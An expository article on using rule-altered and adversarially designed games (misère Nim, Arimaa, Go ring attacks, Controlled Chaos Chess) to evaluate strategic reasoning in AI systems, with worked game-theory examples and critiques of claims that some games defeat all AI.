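# Using adversarially designed and rule-altered games to evaluate strategic reasoning in AI systems

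## What games can test and what changing their rules does

Game-based evaluation measures an artificial intelligence (AI) system's abilities by recording how well it plays a game. Researchers began with chess and have since used Go, poker and video games. They have tested large language models (programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next) on nearly any game whose rules fit on a page. They usually hope to measure strategic reasoning, which means choosing actions by working out their later consequences, including how other players will respond. But a model trained on thousands of chess games may find a good move because it has seen the position before. Some designers have therefore built games in which a particular way of playing fails, and some experimenters have changed the rules of familiar games so that remembered moves no longer work. A poor score in such a game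 may mean that the player is weak or that no player could have done well.

### Why games make convenient tests

*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) gave reasons for working on chess that still hold. The rules fix the legal moves and the goal exactly, the problem is neither trivial nor hopeless, and people generally think that playing well requires thought. Shannon hoped that a solution would help with other problems, such as routing telephone calls and translating languages. Seventy-five years later, Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* makes a similar case for Kaggle Game Arena, a public platform on which language models play one another. No human has to judge who won. The test also stays useful as models improve, because the opponent responds. Once models score near 100% on a fixed set of questions, their scores hardly distinguish them, but they can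 still play each other.

*Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang et al., 2025) defines a game as a set of states, the actions available to players, rules for which actions are valid and which states they lead to, and a goal that assigns rewards to states. An experimenter can change any of these parts, or only the wording used to describe them.

Games also differ in what the players can see. In a game of perfect information, such as chess, each player knows every earlier move. Poker is a game of imperfect information because players cannot see their opponents' cards. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) explains that the platform added poker and Werewolf, a party game of secret roles, because real decisions rarely rest on complete information.

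### Trees, search and evaluation

A game tree contains every legal move from a position, every reply to each of those moves, and so on to the end of play. Search means exploring part of that tree before choosing a move. Backward induction works through the whole tree, starting from the final positions, where the rules determine the result. It then assigns each preceding position the best result available to the player whose turn it is, and repeats this step until it reaches the starting position.

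Chess has too many possible continuations for a program to examine them all. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, which gives about a thousand continuations for one move by each side and about 10^120 over a 40-move game. A machine that examined one of these every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Programs therefore stop searching early and apply an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position without playing it out. Shannon's example function gave a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, with small corrections for weak pawns and the number of available moves. In his worked example, White has three moves, and Black's best replies limit White to scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1. Choosing the move with the best worst-case outcome is called minimax.

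Self-play learning replaces the hand-written formula. The program plays against itself many times and adjusts its evaluations and move preferences according to who wins. DeepMind's AlphaZero combined an evaluation learned this way with a search of the game tree.

Changing a game's rules can make a player's evaluation of positions unreliable without affecting its search procedure. If players won at chess by losing all their pieces, the same search procedure could be used with the new rules, but Shannon's piece values would favour the wrong moves. Much of what a strong player knows about a game is similar to those piece values in that it summarises past experience under one set of rules.

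### What Zermelo's theorem settles

Zermelo's theorem concerns two-player games of perfect information without chance. *On Zermelo's theorem* (Amir and Evstigneev, 2016) proves a version for games in which the players alternate moves and play ends after finitely many stages. In such a game, either the first player has a winning strategy, or the second player has one, or each has a strategy that guarantees at least a draw. Backward induction shows why. Every final position is a win, a loss or a draw, so by working back from the end, we can assign one of these three results to each earlier position.

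Zermelo himself never used backward induction in his 1913 paper on chess, as Schwalbe and Walker (1997), who translated it, point out in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*. They also note that he allowed play to go on forever and counted it as a draw. He mainly wanted to know how many moves a player in a winning position needs to win. He claimed that this number never exceeds the number of positions, because a player who met the same position twice could have played the second move at the first meeting and saved the moves between. In 1927, Dénes Kőnig found that this argument overlooked the possibility that the opponent replies differently the second time. László Kalmár soon filled the gap by proving that a player who can force a win can do so without any position recurring. Larson (2008), in *Introduction to Zermerlo’s 1913 and 1927b*, adds that Zermelo's argument for the three-way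 result was also incomplete, and credits Kalmár with the proof.

Kalmár's description of the winning positions covers games in which positions can repeat, where play may never reach an end from which to reason backwards. It starts with the positions in which player A has already won. It then repeatedly adds every position where A is to move and can reach the set, and every position where B is to move and cannot avoid it, until no more qualify. The same procedure gives B's winning positions. In the remaining positions, both players can avoid losing, possibly by repeating positions for ever. Every position is therefore still a win for A, a win for B or a draw, as long as endless play counts as a draw. If the rules limit repetition instead, the position has to include the relevant history. For example, Shannon's definition of a chess position includes the number of moves since the last capture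 or pawn move, because the 50-move draw rule depends on it. Two boards that look identical can have different values if this number differs.

The three-way result doesn't help anyone choose a move, and Shannon described it as "of the nature of an existence theorem". Suppose, in his example, that chess allowed a player to pass. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black faces the mirror image of a position that had no winning move. White can therefore always secure at least a draw, but the proof doesn't show how. In Nim, where players remove objects from several piles, a short calculation in binary arithmetic classifies every position, and Shannon mentions a machine that already played it perfectly. Zermelo's theorem covers both games equally. A test of strategic reasoning measures whether a player can find the solution that the rules guarantee, which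 depends on the player's time, memory and method.

### One heap, two rules

A small game shows what a rule change can reveal. Two players take turns removing 1 or 2 counters from a heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With 1 or 2 counters left, the player to move takes them all and wins. With 3, either move leaves the opponent 1 or 2, so the player to move loses. With 4 or 5, the player to move can leave 3 and win. The player to move loses at every multiple of 3 because the opponent can always answer 1 with 2 and 2 with 1, so each pair of moves removes 3 counters.

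In misère play, the player who takes the last counter loses. *Word Subtraction Games* (2026) treats a broad family of such games and locates the change at the starting point of the recursion, where a finished game is now a win for the player to move instead of a loss. With 1 counter, the player must take it and loses. With 2 or 3, the player can leave 1 and win. With 4, every move leaves 2 or 3, so the opponent wins. The losing positions are now 1, 4, 7 and so on.

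| Counters in the heap | Best move if the last counter wins | Best move if the last counter loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | take 1 | none, position lost |
| 2 | take 2 | take 1 |
| 3 | none, position lost | take 2 |
| 4 | take 1 | none, position lost |
| 5 | take 2 | take 1 |
| 6 | none, position lost | take 2 |
| 7 | take 1 | none, position lost |
| 8 | take 2 | take 1 |

A player who remembers "leave a multiple of 3" and starts the misère game with 8 counters takes 2, leaving 6. A competent opponent takes 2, leaving 4. The player takes 1, leaving 3, the opponent takes 2, and the player has to take the last counter and loses. A player who reasons backwards takes 1 at the start, leaves 7, and wins. With 5 or 8 counters, the remembered rule always gives the wrong move, while a player choosing at random would be right half the time. Scores below random play from these positions therefore suggest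 that a player is applying the old strategy rather than playing without one.

A correct answer is harder to interpret, because the misère version is also well known and a player could have memorised both rules. *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) includes normal and misère Nim among its tests of language models. It notes that with a single heap the strategy reduces to arithmetic on remainders, which is easy to recall once someone has recognised the game.

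Experimenters can also make a game harder to recognize. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguises four-pile misère Nim as a set of light bulbs that players dim, as piles that they fill up to a target, and as four characters fleeing across a grid. The game tree is the same in every version, so a player who works from the tree should do equally well in each, allowing for the extra effort of reading a story. Switching from normal to misère play, by contrast, barely changes the wording but changes the right moves.

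### What a score depends on

Contamination is the presence of test material, or close copies of it, in a model's training data. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) observe in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* that chess is highly exposed to contamination because opening theory, annotated games and instructional texts are abundant in public text collections. Collins and colleagues tried to avoid the problem with 121 small strategy games, mostly unpublished variants of noughts and crosses. An unpublished game can still resemble widely published ones, so this approach reduces the help a model gets from memory but does not remove it.

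The results from Collins and colleagues also show why a score needs a baseline, meaning the score of a reference player. They asked models to predict the outcome of each game before any play. For the 78 games where they could estimate the result of optimal play, OpenAI's GPT-4, answering without written reasoning, came close to that result 60% of the time. Simulating random players gives 57%, so GPT-4's score is little evidence of even partial understanding. People scored 69%, GPT-5 88% and a program using tree search 91%.

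Where systems play one another, organisers often turn the results into Elo ratings, a system first designed for chess. If player A's rating exceeds player B's by d points, A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

with a win counting as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal ratings give 0.5, a lead of 200 points about 0.76 and a lead of 400 about 0.91. After each game a player's rating moves in proportion to the gap between actual and expected score. Ratings compare players only within a pool, so the leader of a weak pool may still be weak. When Google launched Game Arena in August 2025 it conceded that Stockfish, a specialised chess engine, would beat every leading language model.

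A model's score can also depend on the harness, the software that shows it the game, keeps its notes and passes on its moves. If the harness redraws the board each turn, the model doesn't have to keep track of the pieces itself. A harness that forfeits the game after an illegal move penalizes mistakes that have little to do with strategy.

Construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure, is the most persistent problem. Of the 84 chess studies that Ciancarini and Pareschi mapped, 63 examined the choice of moves and only 17 examined planning. They cite Ruoss and colleagues (2024), who trained a neural network on positions scored by an engine and obtained grandmaster-level play with no explicit search. Strong moves alone therefore do not establish that a system looks ahead step by step. Ciancarini and Pareschi also cite Jenner and colleagues (2024),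 who looked inside Leela Chess Zero, a neural chess engine, and found signals about future moves that influenced the current one. Changing the rules provides some evidence of how a system chooses moves without examining its internals, because methods that produce the same moves in the familiar game can produce different moves under new rules.

### Kinds of change, and games nobody can play well

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, distinguish altered starting conditions and appearances from altered goals and mechanics, and both from rules that the player has to infer. They want tests to concentrate on hidden or shifting rules, since rapid learning is what interests them. For strategic reasoning there is a case for stating the rules plainly, because a player who fails then cannot have failed merely to discover them. Designers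 and experimenters have made changes of six main kinds:

- In an adversarially designed game, the inventor picks rules on which a given kind of program, or planning in general, performs badly.
- In a rule-altered game, the experimenter changes the starting position, the moves or the winning condition of a known game.
- Changed payoffs leave the choices as they were and attach different rewards to them.
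- A generated game is a new one, produced by a program or a language model, with its rules told to the player.
- In a hidden-rule game, the player must find out the rules or the goal by acting.
- In a puzzle with no solution, the experimenter sets a goal out of reach and watches what the player does.

Any of these changes can go too far, or go wrong. People then call the game "unplayable", a word that covers three different faults. The heap can illustrate each of them:

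- A game without skill is one in which better choice of moves does not improve the expected result: if each player must take exactly 1 counter, the size of the heap decides the winner.
- An unwinnable task has a goal that no legal sequence of actions can reach, such as emptying a heap of 9 by taking 2 at a time.
- A broken test rejects correct solutions, or nobody can complete it, because of a fault in its program, budget or scoring: a scorer might still mark moves by the old rule after the last counter has come to mean defeat.

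## Arimaa and Nim, two games that resist one kind of program

After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, the computer engineer Omar Syed set out to design Arimaa, a game that people could play with a chess set but that computers would play badly. Syed and Syed (2003) published the rules and said they had designed the game to resist brute-force search of the game tree. The Arimaa website went further and presented the game as a way to show that computers came nowhere near the intelligence people use in strategy games. Charles Bouton published a complete solution to Nim in 1901, long before anyone wrote a program to play it, yet programs that learn by self-play still have trouble with the game.

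### How Arimaa works against chess programs

In Arimaa, each player has 16 pieces, from strongest to weakest: an elephant, a camel, two horses, two dogs, two cats and eight rabbits. Players first arrange their pieces as they like on their own two back rows. Each turn allows up to four steps, which can be split among several pieces. A step moves a piece to an empty square in front of, behind or beside it, but rabbits cannot step backward. A piece can use two steps to push or pull a weaker enemy piece. A piece cannot move while it is next to a stronger enemy piece, unless a friendly piece is also next to it. Four squares are traps, where a piece disappears if no friendly piece is adjacent. A player normally wins by getting a rabbit to the far row.

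The four steps give a player about 17,000 different moves per turn, compared with about 30 in chess, so one turn by each side gives roughly 290 million continuations instead of about a thousand. The free set-up makes a library of memorised openings nearly useless, because each player can arrange the pieces in 64,864,800 ways. Chess programs also consult tables of solved endings with few pieces left, but a game of Arimaa can end with all 32 pieces on the board.

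*Designing a Winning Arimaa Program* notes that a wide tree is a problem for people too. Wu thinks people cope better because the board changes slowly. Pieces move one square at a time, so a player can plan ahead and reuse a judgement about one corner for several turns. The second obstacle Wu describes is that captures are hard to force. Nothing can push an elephant, and an elephant can defend any trap. Players therefore manoeuvre for small advantages that are hard for an evaluation function to score.

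*Arimaa Is PSPACE-Hard* proves that Arimaa on boards of any size is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Chess and Go are hard in the same sense. The result concerns how the work grows as the board grows, so it doesn't show how well a program can play on the ordinary board.

### The prize and the program that won it

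Syed offered $10,000 to the first developer whose program could beat the best human players before 2020. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, the program had to run on standard hardware and defeat each of three top-ranked players in a three-game series. ICGA's *Arimaa Computer Championship Challenge 2004* records that Syed played the first match himself in 2004 and beat David Fotland's program Bomb 8–0. Bomb won the first five computer championships but, as Fotland (2015) recalls, lost to the human players five times in a row. Wu mentions that Fotland stopped working on Bomb after 2005, yet it held the computer title through 2008. Humans may therefore have won the early matches partly because developers were putting little work into the programs.

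David Wu's program SHARP won the prize, by then $12,000, in April 2015 with seven wins and two losses. It used alpha-beta search, the standard method of chess programs, which finds the same move as minimax but skips branches that cannot change the choice. If the program has found a move that guarantees White +1, and then finds that another move allows a reply that scores −7, it can skip the other replies to that second move. It skips the most branches when it examines good moves first, and in Arimaa it has to find those among thousands of pointless ones.

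Wu first taught SHARP to predict what experts would play. He described each move by features, such as capturing a horse or strengthening the defence of a trap, and fitted a strength γ to each feature from several thousand expert games. The strength of a move is the product of the strengths of its features, and the predicted probability that an expert chooses move *j* is

P(j) = γ(j) / (γ(1) + γ(2) + … + γ(n))

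where *n* is the number of legal moves. On new games, the expert's move fell in the top 1% of the ranking in 81% of positions and in the top 20% in 99%. But ranking all the moves took about a tenth of a second, so SHARP could do it only for the position on the board and not for the many positions inside the tree.

For those, Wu wrote routines in 2015 that directly produced moves likely to matter, such as defending a weak trap or freezing an important enemy piece. These made up about 3% of the legal moves, and by SHARP's own evaluation, the best of them gained about 97% as much over passing as the expert's move did. SHARP searched these moves fully and the rest less deeply. It could also try a promising four-step turn as a whole and then go on to something else, whereas earlier programs often searched one step at a time and had to explore many turns that shared a bad first step.

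Wu had no comparable invention for positional judgement, and wrote thousands of lines of evaluation code by hand. He watched SHARP play with very shallow search, which made its odd choices easier to see, and tested each correction in hundreds or thousands of games against older versions. A term that rewarded placing pieces near the enemy pieces they could most efficiently beat added nearly 80 Elo points, about as much as the new move routines. SHARP gained more than 600 points in two years, which implies winning about 97% of games against its earlier self.

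SHARP was therefore the kind of program that Syed had designed the game to defeat. He had hoped the prize would lead researchers to new approaches, and some tried them. Two projects in 2009 used Monte Carlo tree search, which samples continuations instead of examining them systematically, and another examined as few as five moves per position. Wu reports no significant success for any of them. The older programs had lacked a fast way to tell which moves deserved attention, and SHARP got much of this from human games. Wu did not claim that SHARP clearly outplayed the best people. He thought it had probably needed some luck, and he still considered its openings particularly weak, so the free set-up may have continued to cause trouble.

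### Other designs meant to stop programs

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, contributors to an online discussion proposed features for a new board game that would favour people over machines. One was hidden information that players must use resources to uncover, as an army does by sending out scouts. Another was very long games, because a learning program has trouble working out which of its many moves caused the result. Stratego has both features. Players cannot see an enemy piece's rank until it attacks or is attacked, and a game commonly lasts hundreds of moves. DeepMind's program DeepNash has since learned to play Stratego "like a master", according to *Stratego Master*.

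A contributor also suggested changing the rules during the contest, as in the board game *Betrayal at House on the Hill*, where players learn only partway through which of many scenarios applies. The scenarios would be new ones that no programmer had seen, and players would score only by winning the first time they met each one. No software at the time could have read such rules and acted on them. Language models now can, at least in simple cases. GPT-5, for example, predicted the results of optimal play in the mostly unpublished games of Collins and colleagues better than people did. Several later tests also use previously unseen rules.

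The remaining proposal was a game whose winning method depends on an abstract pattern that a program would be unlikely to find by trial and error. The proposer's example was that 1,001 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are 1,000 holes. He also saw that if the pattern is simple enough to state, a programmer can write it into the program. Nim is a game of this kind.

### The exclusive-or rule in Nim

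In Nim, players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Players can work out who is winning by writing the size of each heap in binary and counting the 1s in each column. Each column with an odd number of 1s gets a 1, and every other column gets a 0. This operation is called exclusive-or, and its result is the nim-sum. The player to move can force a win unless the nim-sum is 0.

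| | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heap of 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Heap of 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Heap of 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum of 1, 3, 5 (equals 7) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heap of 5 reduced to 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Nim-sum of 1, 3, 2 (equals 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To find the winning move, the player combines each heap with the nim-sum by exclusive-or and looks for a result smaller than the heap. Here 1 becomes 6 and 3 becomes 4, which would mean adding counters. But 5 becomes 2, so the player takes 3 counters from the heap of 5.

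The rule works for two reasons. Every move from a position with nim-sum 0 changes exactly one heap, so at least one column changes from even to odd and the nim-sum is no longer 0. From any other position, some heap has a 1 in the leftmost odd column. Combining that heap with the nim-sum turns this 1 into a 0 and can otherwise change only columns further right, so the heap gets smaller and every column becomes even. A player who leaves a nim-sum of 0 can therefore do so again after every reply, and the empty board that ends the game has a nim-sum of 0.

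### Why self-play has trouble with it

The parity of a count is whether it is odd or even, and we can't estimate it from part of the count. Suppose that each of 20 heaps holds either one counter or none, and someone covers one heap. We can't infer who is winning from the other 19, because a counter in the covered heap would reverse the answer. In chess, by contrast, someone who can see most of the board and counts an extra queen will usually guess the winner correctly. A neural network learns through many small adjustments that each improve its guesses slightly, but with parity, few small adjustments improve its guesses before it has learned the full rule.

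Self-play adds a second problem. An AlphaZero-style program has a policy network, which suggests moves, and a value network, which estimates who will win. A tree search uses both to choose moves, and the search results and final scores then train the networks. The program labels every position the eventual winner faced as winning, even those the winner would have lost if the opponent had not blundered. Wrong labels are common early in training. In chess, a slightly better evaluation still leads to better games and so to better labels. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, argue that in large Nim games this cycle of improvement fails to start.

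The researchers built their own AlphaZero-style program and trained it on three Nim boards. The smallest had heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the second added a heap of 11, and the third added another of 13. The program ran 50 search simulations per move on the smallest board, 60 on the second and 100 on the largest.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Value network's accuracy | Policy network's choice of move |
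|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% | well above random |
| 6 | 46,080 | just over 60% | smaller advantage |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50% | almost the same as random |

The 90% value score on the five-heap board is weak evidence that the network learned the rule. Zhou and Riis treat 50% as the score of a guesser, which is right when winning and losing positions are equally common. But only 384 of the board's 3,840 positions have a nim-sum of 0, so a network that always answered "winning" would also score 90%. On the seven-heap board, the same answer would be right about 94% of the time.

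From the opening position with five heaps, the policy network gave a probability of 97.9% to the winning move, which removes the whole heap of 9. After two counters are taken from the heap of 7, leaving heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take 7 counters from the heap of 9. The network instead gave 97.4% to taking 8 from that heap. The value network correctly judged that taking 8 loses, but the search visited the winning move only about nine times in more than 4 million simulations. In a six-heap position where the policy network was less confident in its mistake, a long search found the winning move.

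At the start of the seven-heap game, the program had no useful preference among moves. Under the exclusive-or rule, a player can win by taking 3 from the heap of 9, 7 from the heap of 11 or 11 from the heap of 13. (Zhou and Riis list 7 instead of 3 for the heap of 9, apparently by mistake.) After more than 4 million simulations, the search had given about 1% of its visits to each of the winning moves on the heaps of 11 and 13.

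To find the cause, Zhou and Riis replaced the networks with lookup tables that stored an entry for every position of the five-heap game. With the tables, the program chose the right move about 80% of the time, twice as often as with the policy network. Self-play could therefore find much of the strategy when the program did not have to generalise from one position to another. In another test, each player could take counters only from certain heaps. The program mastered this version within ten rounds of training, which shows that the software worked. This result is weaker evidence about parity, because the best move in every position is to take one counter, and such a uniform strategy would be easy to learn whatever caused the trouble in ordinary Nim.

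Zhou and Riis say they did not try to prove that such programs can never master Nim. They used one kind of network and left several improved versions of AlphaZero untested. Their work appeared in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2026. In March, Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026) described it as showing that the training method fails on an entire category of games. That category is impartial games, in which both players always have the same moves available. By the Sprague–Grundy theorem, each position in a finite impartial game that the last player to move wins is equivalent to a single Nim heap. But parity matters only when several independent heaps are in play. How far the difficulty extends beyond Nim therefore depends on whether a game breaks up into many independent parts, and Zhou and Riis trained their program only on Nim.

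Riis has since found ways around the problem. In *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024), a network sees the previous position as well as the current one. If the previous nim-sum was 0, the current nim-sum depends only on the heap that the opponent changed. Suppose the heaps were 1, 3 and 2 and the opponent reduced the 3 to 2. The exclusive-or of 3 and 2 is 1, so the nim-sum is now 1, and the player can restore it to 0 by removing the heap of 1. With 20 heaps and a million worked examples, a network that saw both positions learned to restore the nim-sum to 0, while one that saw only the current position did poorly. The networks in this experiment were trained to copy correct moves and did not have to discover them by self-play.

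Riis also proves that certain shallow networks cannot compute parity on boards of unlimited size if their depth and the range of their weights stay fixed as the board grows. Ordinary networks need not meet those conditions, so the proof does not explain the failures on five to seven heaps.

### Unusual positions in Go

Go programs trained by self-play became far stronger than any human but still had a large gap in what they had learned. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, an open-source program that Wu wrote after SHARP. The attackers trained a second program only to beat KataGo. It learned to let KataGo form a ring of stones, then surround and capture the ring without KataGo noticing the danger. The attack succeeded even when KataGo's search made up to 10 million visits to positions per move. By 2023 one of the researchers had learned to carry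 it out without a computer and had beaten several superhuman programs.

Zhou and Riis call a player a champion if it gets the best possible result from the standard start against any opponent, and an expert if it finds the best move in every legal position. KataGo was not even a champion, since the attacker beat it under the normal rules of Go, starting from an empty board. Elo ratings had not revealed this weakness because they came from games against opponents that did not play like the attacker. Zhou and Riis measured their Nim program's strength as a champion with Elo ratings against its own earlier versions, and that method could miss the same kind of weakness.

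Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developers had begun some training games from positions containing rings. The resulting networks defended well against the original attacker. But a newly trained attacker won 56% of games against the network of May 2024, even with 65,536 search visits per move.
- Tseng and colleagues put KataGo through nine rounds in which attacker and defender trained against each other. The final defender beat all the attackers it had met in training. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computation as the defender, won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits.
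- They also replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board in a different way. It lost to ring attacks as well.

The defences did make attacks less effective. With 4,096 visits per move, the original attacker had won 97% of games against the undefended network, and the best attacker against the December 2023 network won 65%. The defended networks did not generalise well from one ring to another. The new attackers changed the size of the ring or the stones inside it, and people find all of these versions about equally easy to defend against. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that share its misjudgements. The results cover KataGo's networks only up to May 2024.

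### Catch-Up and random opponents

In *A game that stymies AI*, an article in the mathematics magazine *Plus*, Brams (2022) makes a similar claim about the number game Catch-Up. The players share a pool of the numbers from 1 to *n*. The first player takes one number. After that, each player in turn takes numbers until their total equals or passes the opponent's, and the higher total at the end wins. With the numbers 1, 2 and 3, a first player who takes 2 loses 4–2 if the opponent takes 1 and then 3.

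Brams argues that a learning program could not learn to beat an opponent who chooses at random, because that opponent's moves contain no pattern. He did not test any AI models. He and his colleagues simulated 100,000 games with the numbers 1 to 10 between a random player and each of three fixed strategies. The random player won 41.7% of games against a player who always maximised its lead, 60.9% against one who minimised its lead, and 46.5% against one who took as many numbers as possible.

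The argument fails because a program can learn how often each of its own moves leads to a win without predicting a random opponent's next move. Programs have learned backgammon despite the dice. Brams and his colleagues had themselves shown by backward induction that the second player can force a win with ten numbers, so a program using that solution would beat the random player every time it moved second. Brams discounts the solution as a recipe that humans invented. He is right that the calculation becomes impossible for around 100 numbers, but it is also impossible in chess.

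His results show a problem with testing against a single opponent. The random player usually beat the player that minimised its lead, the minimiser won 79.7% of games against the player that maximised its lead, and the maximiser usually beat the random player. No ranking of the three can predict the usual winner of every pairing, so Elo ratings could not represent these results accurately.

### A few lines that play Nim perfectly

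Nim defeated one way of learning, and a very short program plays it without a mistake. In the following Python code, `^` is exclusive-or:

```
total = 0
for h in heaps:
    total = total ^ h
for i, h in enumerate(heaps):
    if (h ^ total) < h:
        heaps[i] = h ^ total
        break
```

The first loop computes the nim-sum, and the second makes a winning move if there is one. If the nim-sum is 0, there is no winning move, so the program can make any legal move. It needs no search or training, and it handles 50 heaps as easily as 5. A language model that recognises Nim could write it. The self-play program's failure therefore does not show that Nim is beyond AI, just as Bomb's defeats did not show that Arimaa was beyond alpha-beta search.

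Perfect play in Nim proves just as little about strategic reasoning. In misère play, where whoever takes the last counter loses, the program's rule can fail just as the remembered one-heap strategy did. With heaps of 1 and 2, the program still reduces the 2 to 1 and ends up taking the last counter, although it could have won by removing the heap of 2. People have claimed that Prisoners Four and Controlled Chaos Chess defeat every method, not just one. Such a claim requires an argument about the game itself, because someone may still write a program that succeeds even if many others have failed.

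## Prisoners Four and Controlled Chaos Chess, and the claim that rules can remove strategy

The designer of Prisoners Four and Controlled Chaos Chess claims that planning is useless in both games for any player, however much computing power they have. Neither game involves chance or hidden information, but each player can interfere so freely with the other's pieces that, according to the designer, no advantage lasts long enough to be worth planning for. If so, neither game involves skill. The rules contradict this strict form of the claim. Nobody knows how much skill affects the results, because the designer reports no measured games between players of any kind.

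The designer is very probably Rob McCormack, who describes himself as an engineer, educator and entrepreneur exploring the limits of strategic reasoning in AI. He published a companion game, Superposition Checkers, under his own name, and his description of it repeats a table from the account of Controlled Chaos Chess and, almost word for word, several sentences from the account of Prisoners Four. GreaterWrong's *Chess*, an index of forum posts, dates the checkers game to 6 April 2025 and lists no comments on it. A second copy on a website for programmers also had no comments.

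### The rules

Prisoners Four is based on Score Four, a commercial game in which players stack beads on a grid of 4×4 pegs, up to four high, and try to get four of their own colour in a straight line. In Prisoners Four, a player does one of three things each turn:

- place one of their own pieces on top of any stack with room for it
- move any piece, their own or the opponent's, from any level of any stack to the top of any stack with room
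- capture an opponent's piece from any level of any stack and keep it as a prisoner, up to a maximum of four prisoners

Prisoners never return to the board. The game ends when a player has no pieces left to place, and the player with more lines of four wins. If they tie on lines, the player with more prisoners wins. The designer keeps a few more rules in an online repository. Some of these rules are older than Prisoners Four. Meeple Mountain's *Score Four* mentions variants that count lines at the end and others that allow a capture when a player completes a line. The main new rule is that players can move any piece on any turn.

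Controlled Chaos Chess follows the normal rules of chess until a player captures a piece. The capturing player must then relocate any one enemy piece except the king to an empty square on the enemy's own first or second rank. The opponent must immediately do the same, after which normal play resumes until the next capture. A relocated piece may not give check, threaten another piece or capture anything. To prevent endless loops, the designer added a rule that a capture that gives check or checkmate does not trigger relocations.

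Superposition Checkers applies the same idea to draughts, except that the relocated piece can go to any empty square on the board.

### Why instability might defeat planning

Suppose a chess program looks four moves ahead and scores the positions it finds there. The scores are useful because a player who is a rook ahead after four moves will usually still be a rook ahead after six. If the fifth move could reverse any score, the scores would have little to do with the result. Searching five moves ahead wouldn't help, because the sixth move could reverse those scores too. A program that learned from past games would have the same trouble, since the patterns it learned would not predict who would win.

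That is the designer's strongest argument, and such game trees can exist. Someone could build one by tossing a coin to decide the winner at each final position. Positions in the middle of the game would then give no clue to who was ahead, and a search that stopped before the end would be nearly worthless. The designer accepts that programs can still build a game tree for Prisoners Four, but thinks no branch leads anywhere stable. He challenges sceptics to name one strategy that works when the opponent can undo it on the next turn.

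### What the opponent cannot undo

In Prisoners Four, a piece that becomes a prisoner remains one for the rest of the game. Placed pieces never return to a player's supply, so every placement brings the end of the game closer. Even a relocation can be hard to reverse. When a player takes a piece from the bottom of a stack, the pieces above it drop down, and the opponent can return the piece only to the top.

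A player can use these facts to win. Suppose each player starts with 32 pieces, half of what the frame holds, and the game stops as soon as one player places their last piece. White places a piece on every turn, while Black places none and spends every turn moving or capturing White's pieces. By the time White has one piece left to place, 31 have gone onto the board and Black has captured at most four, so at least 27 remain on the board.

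- If some stack is already four high, White has a vertical line and can put the last piece anywhere else.
- If some stack is three high, White puts the last piece on top and completes a vertical line.
- If no stack is higher than two, the 27 pieces occupy at least 14 of the 16 pegs. The two empty pegs can spoil at most two of the four rows along the bottom, so White has at least two complete rows.

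Black has no pieces on the board and therefore no lines. White wins however Black rearranges the pieces, so a player who only undoes the opponent's work is certain to lose.

A sensible Black would also place pieces, which makes the winner much harder to predict. Looking ahead would still matter near the end. A player with one piece left can end the game on any turn by placing it, so the opponent must avoid leaving any position in which doing so would leave that player ahead. Checking for this doesn't take much computation. With 30 pieces on the board and every stack open, a player has about 500 legal moves, mostly relocations, compared with about 17,000 in Arimaa.

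In Controlled Chaos Chess, relocations never bring back a captured piece, and checkmate still wins. Each capture lets the opponent relocate only one piece, so a player with ten pieces still has nine where they were. This weakens the designer's argument that having more pieces is a liability because the opponent has more of them to relocate. A king and queen can still force checkmate against a lone king in the ordinary way, because the stronger side has nothing left to capture and so triggers no more relocations. Captures that give check win material without letting the opponent relocate anything.

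The relocations widen the game tree. After an early capture, each player might be able to relocate about 14 of the opponent's pieces to any of five empty squares. That allows about 70 relocations each, or roughly 5,000 combinations, before the restrictions rule some out. A single Arimaa turn still offers more choices, and the relocations happen only after a capture.

The designer's own comments suggest that some choices are better than others. He expects players to use relocations to punish each other as much as they can, which would be impossible if all relocations were equally good. He also says players must learn to avoid opening traps such as Fool's Mate, the quickest checkmate in chess. Someone who knows that trap will score better than someone who doesn't.

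### One rule that beats random play

An author using the name Vitae A. Reignee has published a similar game, Butterfly Wings 4, on a 6×6×6 grid. The first player to get four in a row wins, but when a player has three in a row, the opponent may sacrifice a piece and reposition up to two others. Reignee's *The First Provable AI-Proof Game* challenges researchers to build any AI system that outperforms random play.

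A very simple program meets this challenge. It plays a move that wins at once if there is one, and otherwise chooses at random. No move can be better than a certain win, so this program never does worse than a random player in the same position. It does better overall because a random player sometimes has a winning move and misses it.

The same reasoning applies to checkmate in Controlled Chaos Chess and to the final placement in Prisoners Four. Looking one move ahead improves the expected result in each game, so none of the three is strictly a game without skill. The argument doesn't show how much skill matters beyond that, and a game might reward very little besides spotting an immediate win.

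### Solving a game and having a strategy

Both of the designer's main games have a finite number of positions. In Prisoners Four, a position includes the board, the prisoners and the pieces left in each player's supply. Players could relocate pieces forever, but by Kalmár's argument every position is still a win for one player or a draw, as long as endless play counts as a draw.

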